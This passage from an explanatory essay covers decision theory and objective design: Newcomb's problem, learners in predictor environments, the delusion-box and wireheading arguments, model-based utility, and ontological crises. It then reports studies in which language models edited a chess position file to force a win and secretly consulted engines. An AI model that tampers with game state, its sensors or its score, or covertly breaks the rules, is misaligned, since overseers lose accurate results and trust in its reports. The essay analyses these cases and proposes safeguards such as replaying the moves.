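is the squared difference between *p* and the actual probability. That is 0 for an announcement of 0.5 and 0.01 for 0 or 1, so honesty is best again. One bank would not be enough. The average of any score based on a single yes-or-no result changes in a straight line with the probability, and the squared error doesn't.

### Newcomb's problem

A forecaster's output can affect the event it predicts. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, someone else's prediction about the agent affects how much the agent can win. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

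| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs pass the replacement test, since anyone who takes both boxes when the opaque one is full gets $1,001,000.

Let *x* be the probability that the opaque box is full. Taking it alone is worth 1,000,000*x* on average, and taking both is worth 1,000,000*x* + 1,000. If *x* is the same in both cases, taking both boxes is always better by $1,000. But suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about either kind of agent. Then the average winnings are:

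- 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 for an agent whose policy is to take only the opaque box
- 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000 for an agent whose policy is to take both.

Some philosophers say that an agent already facing the boxes should take both because its choice can no longer change what is inside, while others say it should take one because agents who do so end up richer. But a planner who chooses the agent's policy before the predictor acts, and wants the highest average winnings, should have the agent take one box.

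Backward induction gives the other answer, which is to take both boxes. In the ordinary planning model, the probability of the next state, P(s' | s, a), depends only on the current state and the agent's act. Once the predictor has acted, the state is either "full" or "empty". Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in each state, so the planner selects it in both and then works back to the start. There the model requires a single probability that the box will be full, but that probability is 0.99 if the policy is to take one box and 0.01 if it is to take both. The model would therefore have to be P(s' | s, a, π), where π is the policy the planner has not yet found.

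We can sometimes avoid this by leaving the contents of the box out of the state. The model then has one state, where taking one box leads to $1,000,000 with probability 0.99. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) note in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that this works if the predictor has a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor can't foresee.

No fixed list of acts and their results can describe the problem if the predictor responds to the agent's probabilities. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability *p*, and the predictor fills the box with the same probability. On any one occasion, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so the value of each act depends on the policy. The policy as a whole is worth 1,000 + 999,000*p*, which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

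### What a learner does in such an environment

Bell and colleagues study decision processes in which both the next state and the reward can depend on the policy. In their practical example, an experimenter randomly makes a self-driving car drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving may look better. But if all such cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them, and careful driving gets worse results than the experiment suggested.

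Some learners use Q-learning or a similar method and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimated value. If such a learner's estimates become accurate and its policy converges, the policy is provably *ratifiable*, which means that every action the learner takes is best given that it follows that policy.

In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. Suppose a learner starts by taking one box nearly every time, so the opaque box is nearly always full. When it occasionally takes both, it gets an extra $1,000, so it does this more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, but taking both is still $1,000 better than taking one. The learner keeps shifting towards taking both until it gets $1,000 each time instead of $1,000,000. A learner that stops experimenting early might settle on one box, but only because it never finds out what taking both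 would pay.

Sometimes the learner never settles on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities and dies if Death has predicted the choice correctly. The best policy is to choose each city half the time, and no other policy is ratifiable. A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimated value, apart from rare experiments, never mixes evenly, so its policy never converges. In a version where one city was less dangerous, learners that randomise more gradually reliably learned the best policy, going there two-thirds of the time, provided they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which even these learners almost surely never settle.

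A learner could avoid these failures by estimating the value of whole policies, although Bell and colleagues say it is unclear how practical this would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) follows a related idea and implements an agent that plans for the worst average result across a set of possible environments. So far, the implementation covers only problems with a single state and a finite number of outcomes.

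An environment can also respond to what the agent would do in situations it never reaches. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues) considers environments that do this by simulating the agent. Such an environment could treat the strategies "D, then G" and "D, then H" differently in Osborne's game, even though the agent plays D in both cases.

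Backward induction needs both an agent-independent objective and agent-independent *dynamics*, meaning that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the players' moves. Chess has both. Even an opponent who could predict every move would not change the value of a position, because that value is the result a player can guarantee against any replies.

A planner can restore the ordinary model by treating the choice of a whole policy as the agent's first move. The predictor's action then depends only on a move the agent has already made. In Newcomb's problem, the planner then has only two definite policies to compare. But if the agent has many separate choices, the planner has to compare whole plans, as in the example of the mother with one treat.

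## Does the method still work when the state is the physical world?

The rules of the stone game list every state and every way a player can change it, so a planner doesn't have to check whether `score` has received the right pile. When a program acts on a computer or in a building, its objective has to read the state from something physical, such as a file, a sensor or a model the program has learned. Any of these can be wrong, and the program may be able to change it.

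### Three places to read the score

Suppose a delivery robot should get 1 point if a parcel reaches the depot and 0 otherwise. A scanner at the depot door reads parcel labels and signals "delivered". The designer could define the objective on the scanner's signal, on the world as the robot's model describes it, or on what actually happened to the parcel.

| What happens | Score from the scanner | Score from the robot's model | Score from the true state |
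| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The robot delivers the parcel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The robot shows the scanner a copy of the label and leaves the parcel in the van | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot delivers a box that a thief has secretly emptied | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the scanner's signal is the objective, the robot has a reason to copy labels, which is easier than carrying parcels. An objective that uses the model removes this reason if the model correctly represents what a copied label does. It still counts the empty box as a success, though. Only the true state always gives the score the designer wants, and no program can read it directly. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) calls the true state the ideal but impossible basis for an objective, and says that designers commonly use the agent's observations instead.

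### Controlling the observations

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau argued that most agents whose score depends on their observations would learn to control those observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a small program to the box. The program can pass on the real observation or replace it with another.

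An agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It assigns probability *P* to the existence of a delusion box, and it would earn an average reward of *r* without using the box.

- If it tries to use the box, it expects at least *P* × 1, since a working box can always show the maximum reward.
- If it doesn't, it expects at most *P* × *r* + (1 - *P*) × 1, even if a world without a box would give it the maximum reward at every step.

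The agent therefore prefers the box once

P > 1/(2 - r).

An agent that earns 0.5 by honest work will use the box by the time it is 67% sure the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 will do so by the time it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that sure.

They make similar arguments about agents with other objectives. One agent wants to see a particular sequence of observations, and each step of delay halves the value of seeing it. If the box can produce the sequence in three steps and real work would take ten, the agent prefers the box when *P* is above 2^(3 - 10), or 1/128. Another agent wants to predict its next observation, so it makes the box show something simple. The newspaper in the previous section could improve its score by making bank runs more predictable, but this agent doesn't need to affect the bank.

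The exception is an agent whose objective is to rule out as many descriptions of the world as possible. It already knows what it told the box to show, so it learns nothing about the world from looking at the display, and it will not keep using the box.

Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can alter the agent's program. In a simple case, the program can only stay the same or be replaced by a useless one. The best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its program, because the box supplies the maximum reward for as long as the program survives. Ring and Orseau describe most of these results as arguments rather than full proofs.

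None of this requires the objective to depend on the agent. If the outcome is the sequence of observations, the objective passes the replacement test, because the same sequence of rewards has the same total whoever receives it. Backward induction also works, but the plan it finds is to use the box.

### Scoring a variable the agent can't see

Hibbard replied that the agent should first infer a model of the world from its actions and observations, and then calculate its score from the states in that model. The agent can't be certain of the hidden states, so it averages over them:

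u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

Here *h* is the history of actions and observations, *q* is the model, and *z* is a possible history of hidden states.

His first example has three variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, each of which is 0 or 1. The agent has two displays, which normally show *s* and *v*. At each step, *v* takes the previous value of *r*, and *r* takes the previous value of *s*. The new *s* is 1 if exactly one of the previous *r* and *v* was 1, and 0 otherwise, except that it comes out the wrong way round 1% of the time. Without any errors, the variables can go through this cycle:

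| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *s* (displayed) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *r* (hidden) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *v* (displayed) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent can also make the displays show whatever it likes, which gives it a delusion box, but it can't affect the three variables. Its objective is to name the current value of "the variable that the displays don't show", and it gets 1 point for each correct answer.

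The agent first has to discover that such a variable exists. At steps 1 and 4 the displays show the same pair, 1 and 0, but different pairs follow, so something else must affect what comes next. If the agent overrides the displays for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually continues as if the agent had not intervened, which shows that the displays don't control it. Hibbard argues that the agent would very likely learn the correct rules during a training period with a separate objective. He also wrote a short program that tried 1,458 simple alternatives, and only the correct rules fitted the cycle.

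Once the agent has this model, it can work out *r*, because *r* is always the value *s* had one step earlier. An agent that leaves the displays alone therefore answers correctly every time. If it overrides them, it has to calculate *r* from the last real values it saw, and the random errors accumulate. Its answer would be right about 95% of the time after ten steps and 66% after 100. Hibbard proves that an agent with this model and objective will not override the displays.

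In his second example, the agent can normally see the variable it is scored on. The variable takes a new random value every four steps, and the agent has to predict it one step ahead. An agent that watches is right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages 0.875. For comparison, suppose another agent only has to match whatever its display shows:

| Objective | Average if it leaves the display alone | Average if it controls the display |
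| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict what the display will show | 0.875 | 1 |
| Predict the variable in the model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove anything about agents in general. The examples also depend on the world being partly random. In a world without chance, an agent with an accurate model could calculate every later state, so it would lose nothing by covering its own sensors.

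An agent might also try to replace its objective with an easier one. Hibbard proves that it won't if it changes its program only when the change is a strict improvement by its current objective, and if nothing else can alter the program. The agents in an earlier section were different because their designers let them learn their objective from events they could influence.

### What the designer has to know in advance

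Hibbard distinguishes three cases by how much the designer knows about the environment. In chess, the designer knows everything and can write the objective directly in terms of the environment's states. In the physical world, the designer knows some things and can describe what matters, such as "John Smith is healthy". The agent then has to find something in its learned model that fits the description. If the designer knows nothing, there is nothing to describe, so no such objective can be defined.

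Even in Hibbard's small example, the description would have matched nothing if there had been no hidden variable, and would have been ambiguous if there had been two. He adds that a reward signal doesn't avoid the problem, because knowing that a signal accurately indicates what the agent should do is already substantial knowledge about the environment.

A model-based objective also makes the replacement test harder to apply, because two robots with different models can give different scores to the same delivery. If the designer fixes the method of learning the model, two robots with the same history of actions and observations will have the same model and the same score. The objective then passes the test if the outcome is defined as that history, but not if it is defined as only the parcel's final location.

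The robot has a fixed objective over parcels and an uncertain estimate of where they are. In this it resembles a chess program with an evaluation function, but AlphaZero could check its estimates against the results of finished games, whereas the robot that delivered an empty box may never receive a corrected score.

In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that his method needs an accurate model. He argues that agents without one have simpler problems than self-delusion. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

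### When the model's categories change

A more accurate model can cause a different problem. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its objective defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects. The objective would then refer to something the model doesn't include.

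One could avoid this problem by defining the objective on observations, since the agent's possible observations stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because people care about effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a substitute that the agent may manipulate. Defining the objective on observations therefore exposes it to Ring and Orseau's argument.

De Blanc's own method translates each state of the new model into states of the old one, possibly with probabilities. The score of a new state is then the average score of its translations. To find a good translation, a program also looks for one in the opposite direction. It then checks how well each model can predict the other:

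1. Translate a new state into old states.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action will do.
3. Translate the prediction back and compare it with the new model's prediction.
4. Do the same in the other direction, and compare what the two models predict the agent will see.

The program adjusts both translations to make the total mismatch as small as possible.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at either end, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best translation from ten runs was:

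| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The old goal was place 4, so place 5 now scores 1 and all the others score 0, as expected. But if the old goal had been place 2, the same translation would give 1 to the new place 2 and about 0.5 to the new place 3. The agent would treat standing in the middle as half a success, although the original goal did not include partial success.

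De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, it needs too much computation for large ones, and his program produced different translations from different starting points. Chess programs don't need such a translation because the rules of chess define the squares and pieces, which stay the same even if a program learns to evaluate positions differently.

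### Language models that altered the position

In early 2025, Palisade Research, which studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, tested how language models would try to win at chess against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any of them. The models also had access to the computer running the game. TIME reported that some models changed the file that stored the position, which could make Stockfish resign.

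The seven models were OpenAI's o1-preview, o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. Only o1-preview and R1 tried to interfere with the game without hints from the researchers. According to TIME, o1-preview tried in 37% of runs and succeeded in 6%, while R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded.

Press accounts differ on the number of runs. TIME reported hundreds for each model, but another account gave 45 attempts in 122 games for o1-preview and 11 in 74 for R1. By that count, R1's rate would be 15%, and the margin of error for o1-preview's 37% would be about 9 percentage points either way.

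Jeffrey Ladish, one of the researchers, told TIME that the rates were approximate because companies change their models without telling users. In preliminary tests, o1-preview had interfered more often. That rate later fell, possibly because OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, so the researchers excluded those results. They thought the study underestimated R1's success rate because heavy demand made its service unstable and limited its time to think.

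Klein, in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never interfered at first, but did so in more than two-thirds of runs when the prompt emphasised how strong Stockfish was. Klein also noticed that an altered position printed in the study was a draw, because White could capture Black's queen immediately. If that position was printed correctly, the change could succeed only because of how Stockfish responded to it.

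### Was it cheating?

Critics objected to both the design and the word "cheating". Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* reports that Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, considered the word anthropomorphic because the set-up allowed the models to change the board. Others pointed out that the models were told to win, not to play chess, and that it is normal for programmers to edit positions when testing an engine. David Joerg of Chess.com told Klein that AI is "extremely literal" and that people need to state their rules exactly.

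Defenders of the study replied that the models know the rules of chess and that most of them didn't interfere under the same instructions. TIME reports that in one run o1-preview wrote that its task was to beat a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It evidently distinguished beating the engine from winning fairly, but this doesn't settle which one it was told to do.

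Later tests suggest that wording matters a great deal. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) had current models play chess and Go from favourable positions, so that winning honestly seemed possible. They measured whether the models secretly got help from a game engine, not whether they altered the position. They intended the prompts and surroundings to make clear that the models should play by themselves.

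| Model | Games with an attempt to use the engine |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% |

The software through which a model acts also affected the results. GPT-6 Astra's rate rose from 25% with OpenAI's own software to 57.5% with a general-purpose alternative, while the same kind of switch lowered Kimi K3's rate from about 31% to 14%.

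Phan and colleagues also repeated a chess test that Dean Valentine had published the same month. They thought his prompt, which asked models to beat the best chess algorithms, didn't make clear whether engine help was allowed. When they changed one sentence to ask models to show their chess ability against other players, the rate of cheating fell sharply. This supports the critics' point about ambiguous instructions. But several models in the table used the engine often, even though the task was meant to rule it out, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain everything.

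### Which state does the function read?

The weakness in the altered chess games comes from reading the result from a stored file, not from defining the objective on states. "The stored file shows a win for Black" and "Black has won a game of chess" are both functions of the state of the world, and neither refers to the player, but changing the file achieves only the first. An agent-dependent objective that used the same file would have the same weakness. For example, "result minus what the player expected" would also increase if someone altered the result.

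The mistake is partly in which state the function reads and partly in the list of moves. The Python function `legal` contains no move that rewrites the board, but the computer allowed one. A designer can check for this by replaying the whole game from the start:

```python
def replayed_score(moves, role):
    state = START
    for m in moves:
        if m not in legal(state):
            return None              # not a legal game
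        state = result(state, m)
    return score(state, role) if terminal(state) else None
```

This would reject a position that no sequence of recorded moves produces. It would not detect a false record of a legal game, so the list of moves must also be stored where the player can't change it.

*Game Arena* (2026), another test of language models at chess, keeps control of the position and checks every move. If a model proposes an illegal move, it gets up to three more attempts and loses if all fail. As long as the surrounding software is secure, the model can affect the position only by choosing legal moves, as the rules assume.

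The 2025 study is also only indirect evidence about planners that maximise a written objective. The researchers gave the models an instruction in English, and nobody knows exactly what objective, if any, a language model has when it follows instructions. Ring and Orseau's argument is about agents that do maximise a stated function, but it relies on an imaginary box and doesn't show how often real programs would find such a box.

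Separating the score from the player is easier for a board game than for a robot. A chess server can refuse everything except legal moves. The delivery robot has to handle the parcels and labels that determine its score, and its designer can't list everything it might do with them. Backward induction can still find the best plan in the robot's model, but its guarantee covers only the actions and effects that the model includes. If the model leaves out label copying, the planner won't consider it. If the robot later learns that labels can be copied, it may have a reason to copy them if its objective refers to the scanner rather than the parcel.
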